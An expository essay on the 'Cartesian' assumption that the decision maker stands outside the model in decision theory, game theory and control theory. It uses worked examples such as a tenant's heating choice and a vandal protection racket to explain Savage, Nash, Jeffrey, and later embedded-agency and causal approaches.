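# The decision maker outside the model in decision theory, game theory and control theory

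## What it means to place the decision maker outside the model

Decision theorists study one person who must act without knowing all the facts. Game theorists study several people whose results depend on each other's choices, and control engineers study devices that keep a machine or process near a desired condition. In all three fields, the mathematical models in textbooks describe a system in detail but describe whoever or whatever acts on it much less fully.

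Cartesian separation is the modelling assumption that the decision maker is outside the system being described and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The assumption is easy to miss because the notation introduces it before anyone writes an axiom or equation. A simple example, a tenant who wants her room to be warm, illustrates it.

### One room in three notations

The usual notation for decisions under uncertainty comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of his book of 1954, starts from a world about which a person is uncertain. A state is a description of that world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is "anything that may happen to the person", and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. His own illustration was a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that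 might be rotten. The tenant, going to bed, has this table:

| Act | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Leave heating on | warm room, a bill (6) | warm room, a bill (6) |
| Turn heating off | freezing room, no bill (0) | pleasant room, no bill (10) |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much she wants each consequence. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each weighted by the probability of the state in which it occurs: EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. The standard advice is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. If she thinks a cold night as likely as a mild one, leaving the heating on has expected utility 6 and turning it off has 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 10 = 5, so she leaves it on. If she thinks the chance of a cold night is below 40 per cent, turning it off has the higher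 expected utility.

The tenant does not appear in the table's columns, which list the states. Thoma's *Decision Theory* explains that states are conditions outside the chooser's control. The cells describe what happens to her, and Savage remarks that one might call these consequences states of the person, as opposed to states of the world. The table has no entry for her act of choosing a row, and it assigns no probabilities to the rows.

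Now suppose her gas comes from a small local firm, which must decide the same evening whether to buy extra gas. If she heats and the firm has not bought any, it pays emergency prices and passes them on to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says that decision theorists treat outcomes as "moves of nature" (as in the first table), while a player in a game has to work out what another reasoner will do. In each cell below, the tenant's payoff comes first.

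| | Firm buys extra gas | Firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Heating off | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game by its players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation the player could face in the game. In the gas game, each player moves once, so a strategy is a single move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. The gas game has two equilibria that involve no chance: heating on with extra gas bought, and heating off with no extra gas bought.

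A player can also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the player's pure strategies. The gas game has a mixed equilibrium too. If the firm buys with probability 1/3, the tenant's expected payoff is 1 from either choice. If she heats with probability 1/2, the firm's expected payoff is 1/2 from either choice, so neither can gain by changing strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

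This model includes the tenant as a player, with a list of strategies and a payoff function, but it leaves out her deliberation. Nash's definition also places her outside the model when it considers her choice, because it varies her strategy while holding everyone else's fixed. It does the same for each player in turn, so each one treats the others' strategies as given, just as Savage's chooser treats the world.

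The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of holding the other players fixed. Two suspects are questioned separately, and each decides whether to keep quiet (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect).

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where both get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

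A control engineer draws the same room as a loop. Course slides from the University of Illinois call the system to be controlled the plant. Sensors measure the plant, actuators act on it, and a controller turns the measurements into actions. Here the plant is the room and the controller is a thermostat. Let T be the room's temperature in a given hour, W the temperature outside and u the heating that the radiator supplies. Suppose the next hour's temperature is T + 0.1(W − T) + u. The thermostat reads T and sets u = 0.4(20 − T), where 20 degrees is the reference, the temperature somebody asked for. The room settles at 17 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside, and at 15 when it is −5. If the radiator's output stayed fixed at the level that held the room at 17, the room would fall to 7 when it was −5 outside.

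The loop's steadiness comes from feedback, which Caltech's page for a textbook by Åström and Murray defines as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. The thermostat needs no forecast and no reading of the sunlight through the windows. The New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) points out that it is much better to measure the thing one wants to control than the many things that might affect it.

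The chooser is harder to locate in the loop, because some choices are made inside it and others outside. The thermostat makes the moment-to-moment decisions and has its own equation inside the loop. Whoever asked for 20 degrees and whoever picked the factor 0.4 are outside. Lecture notes from the University of Technology, Iraq (2024), define the person who flips an electric switch as outside the control system and treat a thermostat's setting as an input to it.

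### "Cartesian" and "dualistic"

The adjective "Cartesian" refers to René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that mind and body are different substances. Its use for decision makers comes from theoretical work on artificial intelligence. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) applied "Cartesian dualist" to agents that interact with an environment but are otherwise separate from it, citing Orseau and Ring (2012). In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use the term for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI chooses actions for their expected reward, averaged over all the environments a computer could simulate. Its actions depend on what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy by which it chooses them.

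*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey, gives a longer description using two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he can search for the best input. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is "playing real life". She has no function to optimize, because the environment contains her, and she is too small to store an accurate model of it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic", meaning that they exist outside their environment, "with only set interactions between agent-stuff and environment-stuff". AIXI does differ in kind from its environments, since every environment it considers is computable and AIXI itself is not.

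Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded. Such agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these four features are entangled and do not form a partition. The features describe an agent, but for reading the mathematics of the three fields, it is more useful to ask what the models leave out.

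### The assumptions inside the separation

Six things are either missing from the tenant's models or assumed to be fixed. Each of these assumptions can fail while the other five hold, at least to a good approximation.

The act is not an event in the model, so the tenant's table has no state called "the heating is on tonight". If she also wants to forecast her gas use for the winter, her own future choices become part of what she is uncertain about, though the weather still does not depend on them. Demski and Garrabrant show the difficulty with an agent that may take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, it cannot work out what it would expect *given* that it takes the five, because it would have to divide by the probability of taking the five, which is zero. A version of the agent that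 searches for proofs can do worse. It may prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and therefore take the five, and the statement is then true only because the agent does not take the ten.

Placing the decision maker outside the model means assuming that her acts do not change the probabilities of the states. This assumption fails if the states are "the pipes burst" and "the pipes hold", because the pipes are more likely to burst in a cold house, so the tenant's two acts need different probabilities. Thoma's example is a choice between staying at home, worth 100, and spending a year on a boat, worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not. Say the boat has a 40 per cent chance of being seaworthy overall, but 70 per cent if she decides to live on it. The boat's expected value is 92 using the first probability, which favours staying at home, but 146 using the second, which favours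 the boat. Savage's remedy was to describe the states so that they no longer depend on the act (for the tenant, "the pipes would burst in an unheated house"). The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead weighted each consequence by the probability of the state given the act.

In the model, choosing needs no computation. Savage says in a footnote that his rational person cannot be uncertain about any decidable mathematical proposition, and elsewhere that a perfectly logical person could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. Ian Hacking discusses the difficulty with this in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. Someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The difficulty comes from the computation alone, since the digit does not depend on the bet and the rules need not change. Savage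 knew that this was a large exception. Taken to its extreme, his principle would require a person to choose a policy for their whole life in one decision, which he called "utterly ridiculous", adding that nobody can plan even a picnic that way.

The options and rules are fixed and enforced from outside the model. In the gas game, the firm has two moves. Canceling the tariff in January isn't one of them, and the matrix doesn't specify who would stop the firm from doing it. Nash mentions an enforcer when he contrasts his theory with cooperative games, where players may form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". The umpire has no strategies or payoffs. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, legally enforceable contracts bind the players, so enforcement falls to the courts.

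Placing the decision maker outside the model assumes that nothing in the world anticipates her rule for choosing. Suppose the firm has ten years of the tenant's meter readings, infers that she heats whenever the forecast is below 3 degrees, and sets the evening's price at noon accordingly. By bedtime her act cannot change the price, but a tenant with a different rule would have faced a different one. Decision theorists disagree about whether her act "changes the probability" of a high price, because some count evidence as change and others count only causal influence. A similar problem arises in a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. Two players who run the same program on the same inputs make the same move, so only two of the four outcomes in the table, (3, 3) and (1, 1), can occur. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether such an agent should choose as if it controlled both copies, and leave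 the question open.

When the decision maker is outside the model, sensing, remembering and acting use no resources. In the equations for the room, the thermostat measures T exactly, and storing the number 20 takes no energy. But if the tenant opens the window to feel how cold the night is, the measurement cools the room. Savage allowed for the time and resources that observation takes when he wrote that one must look before one leaps only in so far as looking is not unreasonably slow or expensive. Hibbard adds that real agents draw their resources from the environment, and that the environment can also damage them.

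Wyeth and Hutter formalize an agent, "joint AIXI", that drops the assumption that the act lies outside the model but keeps the assumption of unlimited computing power. The agent predicts its own actions with the same probability distribution as its observations. They prove that, with this change, there are adversarially chosen sequences of actions for which the agent's beliefs fail to learn even an environment that shows it nothing and returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as its reward. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence when choosing its own actions.

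### When the separation does no harm

For one tenant on one night, all six assumptions are close enough to true. The weather does not depend on her radiator, the sums take seconds, and the thermostat uses too little energy to show on the bill. Savage thought that people always work with such "small worlds", cut down to the problem at hand, but he could not formulate criteria for choosing them and suspected that no complete set of criteria existed. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's test, which counts a small model as good enough if the chooser is justified in believing that the full model would give the same answer. Thoma adds that a chooser might reasonably use the small model even when it probably gives a different answer, if the answers are close and the deliberation saved is worth more than the difference.

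Joyce's test can have different results for the same room, depending on who makes the decision. A tenant passes it when she treats the price of gas as a fact about the world. A company that programs a million thermostats probably fails if it does the same, because the gas firm will buy gas and set its prices based on what that program does.

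## Savage's acts as functions from states to consequences

The tenant's heating table assumed her utilities and the chance of a cold night. Savage wanted to derive both from preferences between acts. His book proves that if a person's preferences obey seven postulates, she chooses as if she had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and always picked the act with the highest expected utility. The proof requires her to have preferences over far more acts than are really available to her. Some of these acts make sense only if what happens to her is separate from the world that the states describe.

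### The postulates and the theorem

Savage's first postulate, P1, is that a person's preferences rank all acts. Given any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and her preferences never form a cycle. Savage defended this partly by introspection. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he had no trouble reversing one of the three preferences. He considered leaving some pairs of acts unranked, but guessed that this would be unfruitful.

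P2 comes from a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he buys. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and he restated it without the words "if he knew", which would have needed postulates of their own. His version applies to two acts, f and g, that have the same consequences in every state outside an event B, which is a set of states. Under P2, a person's preference between f and g stays the same if those shared consequences are replaced by other shared ones. This gives a meaning to "she prefers f to g, given B".

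Under P3, learning that an event has happened never changes how she ranks the consequences. Under P4, which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. P5 requires that she prefer some consequence to another. Under P6, if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act on any one of them, to any consequence, leaves her preference as it was. P7 covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences. If she likes act f at least as much as every consequence that act g could give her, then she likes f at least as much as g.

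The probabilities come from bets. Suppose the tenant can win a prize if the night is cold, or the same prize if ten tosses of a fair coin produce one of a list of sequences. There are 1,024 possible sequences. If she prefers the weather bet when the list has 409 sequences and the coin bet when it has 410, then her probability of a cold night is between 0.399 and 0.401. More tosses would narrow the range, and P6 guarantees that the states divide finely enough to leave exactly one number. (It also means that a true Savage world has infinitely many states, so the tenant's table with two columns is a summary of one.)

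Her utilities come from comparing a consequence for certain with a gamble between the best and the worst. If the pleasant room with no bill has a utility of 10 and the freezing room 0, the warm room with a bill has a utility of 6 when she is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the pleasant room and a 40 per cent chance of the freezing one. The theorem fixes the probabilities completely, and the utilities once someone has picked the zero and the unit.

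### Acts that nobody could perform

Having something "for certain" means choosing a constant act, which has the same consequence in every state. Savage needs constant acts early, because he defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between the corresponding constant acts. For the tenant, one constant act gives a pleasant room and no bill whatever the weather, even on the coldest night with the heating off.

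P1 requires her to rank every function from states to consequences, not only the constant acts. Her table has two states and three different consequences, so there are nine such functions, and she can perform two of them. One of the other seven gives her a freezing room on a mild night and a pleasant one on a cold night.

Some philosophers, including Joyce, consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* traces the problem to the internal structure of states. The set of all acts must include some that assign to a state a consequence that contradicts it. The note examines three ways of dealing with these incoherent acts and finds that each limits what an experimenter could learn about beliefs from choices.

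Mathematicians can reduce the demand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that essentially the same theorem follows from just two distinct constant acts, and Bradley had avoided the full set of functions in 2007 by adding structure elsewhere. Gaifman and Liu's result removes most of the impossible certainties. The tenant still has to compare mixtures of acts that no tenant could carry out. (Cartesian frames, a more recent formalism, list only the options that an agent has.)

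Savage's set of acts treats everything that could happen to the chooser as if it were a prize that a bookmaker could attach to any state. Money works more or less this way, so the demand seems natural for bets. A bookmaker can pay out on a cold night as easily as on a mild one. But the temperature of the tenant's room is part of the same physical world as the weather, and nobody can assign it to states at will.

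*Decision Problems*, a chapter by the philosopher Richard Bradley, lists the conditions that Savage's construction puts on states and consequences. The state must determine the consequence of each act, and it must be causally and probabilistically independent of the act. The desirability of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs or on the act that produced it.

Savage saw that this last condition fails for consequences as people ordinarily describe them. Suppose someone going to a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic would not be near water. This looks like a violation of P3. Savage answered that owning a racket is an act, and that the relevant consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach twiddling a new racket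 while everyone else swims. Bradley points out that if consequences must include everything the person cares about, states must be just as detailed. "Taking the bus" is then no longer an act in Savage's sense, because nobody who takes a bus knows what it would lead to in every fully described state.

### A bet on a wife's survival

Describing consequences more fully does not always help. In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), the game theorist Robert Aumann described a man who loves his wife and learns that she needs a dangerous operation. He can bet on her survival or on a coin toss. Even if he thinks he is equally likely to win either bet, he may prefer to bet on her survival, since money would be worth little to him without her.

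Suppose that winning $100 adds 10 to his utility if she lives and 2 if she dies, and that his probability that she lives is 1/2. The bet on her survival is then worth 0.5 · 10 = 5 to him, and the bet on the coin is worth 0.5 · (0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 2) = 3. Getting the $100 for certain is worth 6. An observer who assumes that $100 is worth the same to him whether she lives or dies will conclude that his probability of her survival is 5/6. If the same ratio of 10 to 2 holds for prizes of every size, his preferences among money bets obey P3 and P4, so checking those postulates would not reveal the error.

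The reason is that an act's expected utility is a sum of products p(s) · u(x, s), where x is the consequence in state s. Choices between acts reveal these products, but not how each one divides into a probability and a utility. If we multiply the probability of each state by any positive number k(s) and divide the utilities in that state by the same number, every product is unchanged. (We then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.) Savage's theorem gives a unique probability because it requires the utility of a consequence to be the same in every state, and the husband's beliefs correspond to a different factorization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the probability and utility in the theorem need not be a person's actual beliefs and desires, though these are usually the best explanation of the person's preferences.

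Savage replied that these difficulties were real and serious, but that he was prepared to live with them until something better came along. He also wrote that he would not mind being hanged as long as it did no harm to his health or reputation. He admitted that this might seem grotesque, but he wanted to be able to talk that way so that the theory could cover the danger of being hanged. On the same approach, the husband has to consider having his wife alive and well in the state where the operation kills her.

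The husband's case also shows what can go wrong in a small world. Savage forms a smaller world from a larger one by ignoring distinctions between states. If the large world is a dozen eggs and the small world is the one brown egg among them, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the small world and a set of 2,048 states of the large one. Savage was tempted to always use the whole history of the universe as the world, but thought the idea too vague to be made precise.

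A small-world consequence such as "$100" is itself an act in the grand world, because what it leads to depends on details that the small world omits. Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it obeys the postulates, and a real microcosm only if its probabilities also agree with those of the grand world. The husband's money bets form a pseudo-microcosm in which an event has probability 5/6, while its probability in the grand world is 1/2. Savage thought people were unlikely to be fooled this way, but he had no usable test for the error and called that a reason for caution. The economist Ken Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, takes the restriction to small worlds more seriously than most of Savage's followers have. He argues that Bayesian decision theory, the tradition that Savage's book founded, is valid only where it is always feasible to look before one leaps, and that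 rational choice elsewhere needs a different theory.

### When the act changes the chances

None of this yet involves an act that influences the state. Suppose a driver has to park on a street where a vandal breaks the windscreens of people who do not pay him for protection. Protection costs $10 and a new windscreen costs $400. The chance of damage is 0.05 if she pays and 0.9 if she does not. With "broken" and "intact" as the states, her losses are:

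| | Windscreen broken | Windscreen intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 410 | 10 |
| Do not pay | 400 | 0 |

Not paying is better by $10 in each column. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some, and anyone who accepts Savage's postulates rejects a dominated act unless the states where it is worse have probability zero. If a broken windscreen has the same probability p under both acts, her expected loss is 10 + 400p dollars if she pays and 400p if she does not, so not paying is better whatever the value of p. But the probability is actually 0.05 if she pays and 0.9 if she does not, so her expected losses are 10 + 0.05 · 400 = $30 and 0.9 · 400 = $360 respectively.

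Dominance goes wrong here because the payment affects which column she ends up in. Comparing the rows one column at a time relies on act-state independence (the act must leave the probabilities of the states alone). Jeffrey's separate probabilities for each act give $30 and $360 directly. (Whether those probabilities should measure evidence or causal influence makes no difference here, but it does in Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence about a state that it does not affect.)

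Savage's remedy here is to put the vandal's response into the state. A state then says what would happen under each act, so it is itself a function from acts to consequences. With two acts and two possible fates for the windscreen, there are four:

| State | If she pays | If she does not | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal breaks it regardless | broken | broken | 0.05 |
| Vandal breaks it only if unpaid | intact | broken | 0.85 |
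| Vandal breaks it only if paid | broken | intact | 0 |
| Vandal leaves it alone regardless | intact | intact | 0.10 |

Her payment does not affect what kind of vandal he is, so the states are again independent of her act. The dominance principle therefore applies again, but neither act now dominates the other. The expected losses are $30 and $360.

Savage had already used this device in a small example. He wrote that if the cook did not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, one could admit four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition (good or rotten) and the answer to that question. He thought it obvious that this works in general.

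This works, but the number of acts grows quickly. There are 2⁴ = 16 functions from these four states to "broken" and "intact", and the driver can perform only two of them. One of the other fourteen leaves the windscreen intact in all four states. Another leaves it broken only in the state where the vandal would have left it alone whatever the driver did. Counting the $10 as part of the consequence gives four consequences and 256 functions. With three acts and three consequences, there would be 27 states and more than 7.6 trillion formal acts.

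Some of her beliefs could show only in choices that involve the additional acts. If the four probabilities were 0, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the expected losses would still be $30 and $360, so no choice between paying and not paying could distinguish the two sets of probabilities. A bet on "the vandal breaks it only if unpaid" could, but nobody could settle it, because she either pays or doesn't, and nobody sees what the vandal would have done otherwise.

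Offering her a bet can also change what she does. A driver who stands to win $1,000 if her windscreen breaks will not pay for protection, so her willingness to take that bet reveals little about how likely a break was before anyone offered it. *States and Eventualities*, a 2018 working paper on Savage, argues that axiomatic theories implicitly treat a state as independent of the process by which an observer learns the person's preferences. It calls this an eventuality and reserves the word "state" for a description that resolves all uncertainty. The published version, *States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020), says that the two coincide in simple situations. In harder ones, the analyst must choose between states, which resolve all uncertainty but make the relevant choices unobservable, and contingencies, which keep the choices observable but leave some uncertainty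 unresolved. The four vandals resolve all of the driver's uncertainty about the windscreen, so they are states in this sense.

### Drèze and the timing of a coin toss

The economist Jacques Drèze, by contrast, let the chooser influence the states. Aumann's letter appeared in print as an appendix to Drèze's chapter *Decision Theory with Moral Hazard and State-Dependent Preferences* (1987). Economists call it moral hazard when people can affect, unobserved, the event that determines their payoff, as when an insured driver stops locking the car.

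Drèze started from an assumption about timing in a variant of Savage's theory that Aumann and the statistician Frank Anscombe published in 1963. The variant adds lotteries with known odds, and in it a person does not mind whether a lottery is drawn before or after the state is settled. This is reasonable for someone who cannot influence the state, but not for the driver. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether she gets free insurance that covers the whole $400. If the toss comes before she parks, then on heads she is insured, keeps her $10 and loses nothing, and on tails she pays the vandal and expects to lose $30, so her average loss is $15. If the toss comes the next morning, she has to decide without knowing the result. Her best choice is then to pay, with an expected loss of 10 + 0.05 · 0.5 · 400 = $20, so the early toss is worth $5 to her.

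An observer can learn from the driver's choices that she has some control over the state, without seeing what she does about it. Drèze dropped the assumption that timing is irrelevant and required only that earlier information never makes an act worse. In the resulting theory, a person can bring about any of a set of probability distributions by her own efforts, and she values an act by the best of them: V(f) = max Σ p(s) · u(f(s), s), where the maximum is over the distributions p in the set. Utility may depend on the state. If she has enough influence over the states, her choices can even separate her probabilities from her utilities, which money bets could not do for Aumann's husband. Drèze's driver is still outside the model in one respect, because her efforts appear only as a choice from a set of distributions and no state describes them.

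### Acts as programs

Savage's construction begins with a list of states and a list of consequences, but real choices come with neither. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) point out in *Constructive Decision Theory* that in Savage's own discussion of the rotten egg, the person constructs the states while thinking about the problem, and that theorists began treating the states as given only later. *Constructive Decision Theory* starts instead from the options people choose between, which it describes as programs. A program consists of primitive choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. For example, "If the broker recommends IBM, then buy IBM, else buy Google" is a program. Programs can also contain other programs.

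Their main axiom is called cancellation. In its simplest form, it says that if two lists contain the same choices in a different order, a person cannot weakly prefer each item on the first list to its counterpart on the second and strictly prefer one of them. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that every choice is as good as itself and that preferences are transitive. A stronger version compares the lists separately for each complete set of answers to the tests, and it takes the place of the sure-thing principle. It implies that someone who prefers "if t then a else c" to "if t then b else c" must still prefer the first program when another choice d replaces c in both.

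Blume and colleagues derive from such axioms a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability and a utility such that the person ranks programs by expected utility. All four are part of how she represents the problem, and a modeller could test whether she maximizes expected utility without knowing what she thinks the states are. She may also leave some programs unranked, though Savage had expected allowing this to be unproductive. When she does, the theorems give sets of probabilities or utilities.

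Because a program is a string of symbols, two descriptions of the same fact can count as two different tests. Blume and colleagues use this to explain a 1982 experiment by McNeil and co-workers, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that, of 100 surgical patients, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 radiation patients, all survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Another group read the same results stated as numbers of deaths. In the first group 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent in the second. In Savage's theory the two descriptions give the same acts, so the difference has to be a mistake. In the theory of programs, a person may lack the rule that "34 live" and "66 die" are equivalent, and her choices can then satisfy every axiom.

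Suppose the driver's primitive choices are paying and not paying, and the only test is whether a neighbour has seen the vandal today. That gives four programs that differ in what they do, and she could carry out all four, compared with two out of sixteen. But this advantage depends on the test. Blume and colleagues also allow tests such as "the economy will be strong next year", and nobody can run a program that has to check that before acting. Their theorem also gives one probability over states for all programs, so act-state independence remains, now as a feature of the states that the theorem constructs.

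*Language-based Decisions* (2021), a sequel by Adam Bjorndahl and Halpern, also drops the distinction between states and consequences. In its model, outcomes are themselves states, and a program takes the world from one state to another.

### Causal beliefs from choices

The table of four vandals contains a causal belief, that paying protects the windscreen. Savage's theorem cannot pick that belief out from the rest. Schenone's *Causality* (2018) sets out to derive causal beliefs from preferences in a framework close to Savage's. It gives axioms that are equivalent to the existence of a unique causal graph, whose arrows run from cause to effect and which matches the pattern of independence in the person's beliefs.

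Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, also recover the equations behind the arrows. They use the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. These have exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the other variables. An intervention, written do[Y ← y], replaces the equation for Y with the constant y. In the driver's case, the type of vandal is exogenous, while payment and the condition of the windscreen are endogenous. Paying is the intervention do[payment ← yes]. Acts are programs made of interventions and tests.

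The method infers causal beliefs from indifference. Fix a complete description of the situation, and ask the driver to compare paying with paying *and* having someone guarantee an intact windscreen. If the guarantee adds nothing for her, she thinks that paying is enough to keep the windscreen intact. The exception is a driver who does not care about the windscreen, since her indifference would look the same. Halpern and Piermont prove that five axioms hold if and only if some causal model, probability and utility represent the person's preferences. Besides cancellation, the axioms require that:

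- for each setting of the exogenous variables, she takes at most one complete description of the situation seriously;
- every intervention leads to some definite value for each other variable;
- setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else;
- causation never runs in a circle.

The model is unique exactly when indifference of the uncaring kind never arises.

Here probability and utility apply to the same variables, so Savage's separation between states of the world and states of the person is gone, but other parts of his construction remain. The setting of the exogenous variables plays the role of a Savage state, and its probability is the same whatever the driver does. She also has to rank acts that are not open to her. With two endogenous variables of two values each, there are nine primitive interventions, including the one that does nothing. There are 9⁴ = 6,561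 programs that choose among the nine according to which of the four vandals is present, and many of them set the windscreen directly.

Which variables are exogenous depends on who is choosing. In Halpern and Piermont's example, the Federal Reserve can set the interest rate, but a firm deciding whether to borrow has to take it as given. In either case, the choice has no explanation in the model. When the driver pays, the intervention replaces any equation the model had for payment, so neither the vandal's reputation nor the driver's own habits can cause her to pay.

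## Whether a chooser can assign probabilities to her own acts

In Savage's theory, the driver has a probability for each kind of vandal but none for whether she will pay him. Jeffrey removed this difference in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), using mathematics that was largely Ethan Bolker's work. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, "I pay the vandal", "the windscreen breaks" and "I lose $410" are all propositions, and the driver has a probability and a desirability for each. Critics object that someone choosing an act cannot sensibly estimate how likely she is to choose it.

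### One algebra of propositions

*Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) sets out the theory's axioms. The propositions form an algebra, meaning that any combination of them using "not", "and" and "or" is also in the collection. The driver ranks all of them except the contradiction. Under the averaging axiom, if two propositions cannot both be true and she prefers one to the other, "one or the other" ranks between them.

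The impartiality axiom concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, the chooser is indifferent between them, and C is a better outcome that excludes both. If B is more probable than A, then "A or C" is better news than "B or C", because C is more likely given "A or C" than given "B or C". If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable. The axiom requires this test to have the same result whichever C she uses.

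Bolker proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms and some technical conditions ranks propositions by U(A) = v(A)/P(A), where P is a probability and v is a signed measure, which adds up over incompatible propositions like probability but can be negative. U(A) is the average utility of the worlds where A is true, weighted by each world's probability given A. If exactly one of S₁, S₂ and so on must be true, then U(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A and Sᵢ).

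Suppose the driver is 60 per cent confident that she will pay. With the vandal's habits as before, and with dollars as the measure of desirability, she has this table:

| Proposition | P | U | v = P · U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays, broken | 0.03 | −410 | −12.3 |
| Pays, intact | 0.57 | −10 | −5.7 |
| Does not pay, broken | 0.36 | −400 | −144 |
| Does not pay, intact | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The desirability of paying is −18/0.6 = −30, and that of not paying is −144/0.4 = −360. These match the expected losses from Savage's method, but she did not need a table of four vandals to calculate them. Events that she does not choose also have desirabilities. For example, the desirability of "the windscreen is intact" is −5.7/0.61, or about −9.3. If she were only 10 per cent confident of paying, the desirabilities of the two acts would still be −30 and −360, because v and P would change in proportion for each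 act. The desirability of the intact windscreen would rise to about −5.1, because it would be weaker evidence that she had spent $10.

The axioms alone do not fix the probability function P uniquely. Herrmann lists two ways to make it unique, either by assuming that desirabilities are unbounded in both directions or by adding judgments about which propositions the chooser is more confident of.

Jeffrey thought his theory's main virtue was that it did not rely on gambles. Suppose someone prefers receiving a billion dollars to fine weather. Under Savage's postulates, she must also prefer "nuclear war if this coin lands heads, the billion if tails" to "nuclear war if heads, fine weather if tails". Jeffrey objected that she could take such gambles seriously only by changing her mind about what causes wars. In his theory she compares "war or the billion" with "war or fine weather", using the probabilities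 she actually assigns to each possibility. Suppose war, fine weather and the billion have desirabilities of −1,000, 1 and 100 and probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.000001, and no two of them can happen together. Then "war or fine weather" is worth about −1, while "war or the billion" is worth about −999, because if either war or the billion happens, it is almost certainly war.

### Richness and austerity

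Herrmann uses two requirements to judge whether a decision theory lets a chooser regard herself as part of nature. Richness requires the model to contain all her reasoning, including her reasoning about herself, and to treat propositions about her like any other propositions. Austerity requires it to contain only what she thinks possible. Both requirements concern her own view of the world, so her model may include angels if she believes in them, and neither limits her computing power.

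Savage's theory fails the richness requirement because it gives the chooser no probabilities for her acts and does not represent how she learns which acts are open to her. It fails the austerity requirement because she must rank every function from states to consequences, including those that require causal connections she thinks impossible. Jeffrey's theory meets this requirement because combining propositions logically never creates such a connection. It also comes closer to meeting the richness requirement, but only if she can have probabilities for her own acts.

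### The betting argument

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the chooser's own acts, partly because such probabilities have no use. The driver compares −30 with −360, and those numbers stay the same however likely she is to pay.

His other reason came from the usual way of measuring a person's probabilities, by the odds she will accept. Suppose someone offers the driver a bet that she will not pay the vandal. Without the bet, not paying is worse for her than paying by $330. She therefore accepts any bet with a net gain above $330 and doesn't pay the vandal, and she refuses any bet with a smaller gain. A $1 stake that returns $332 and a $10,000 stake that returns $10,331 are equally attractive to her. Accepting the first bet would normally indicate a probability of at least 0.3 per cent that she won't pay, and accepting the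 second would indicate at least 97 per cent.

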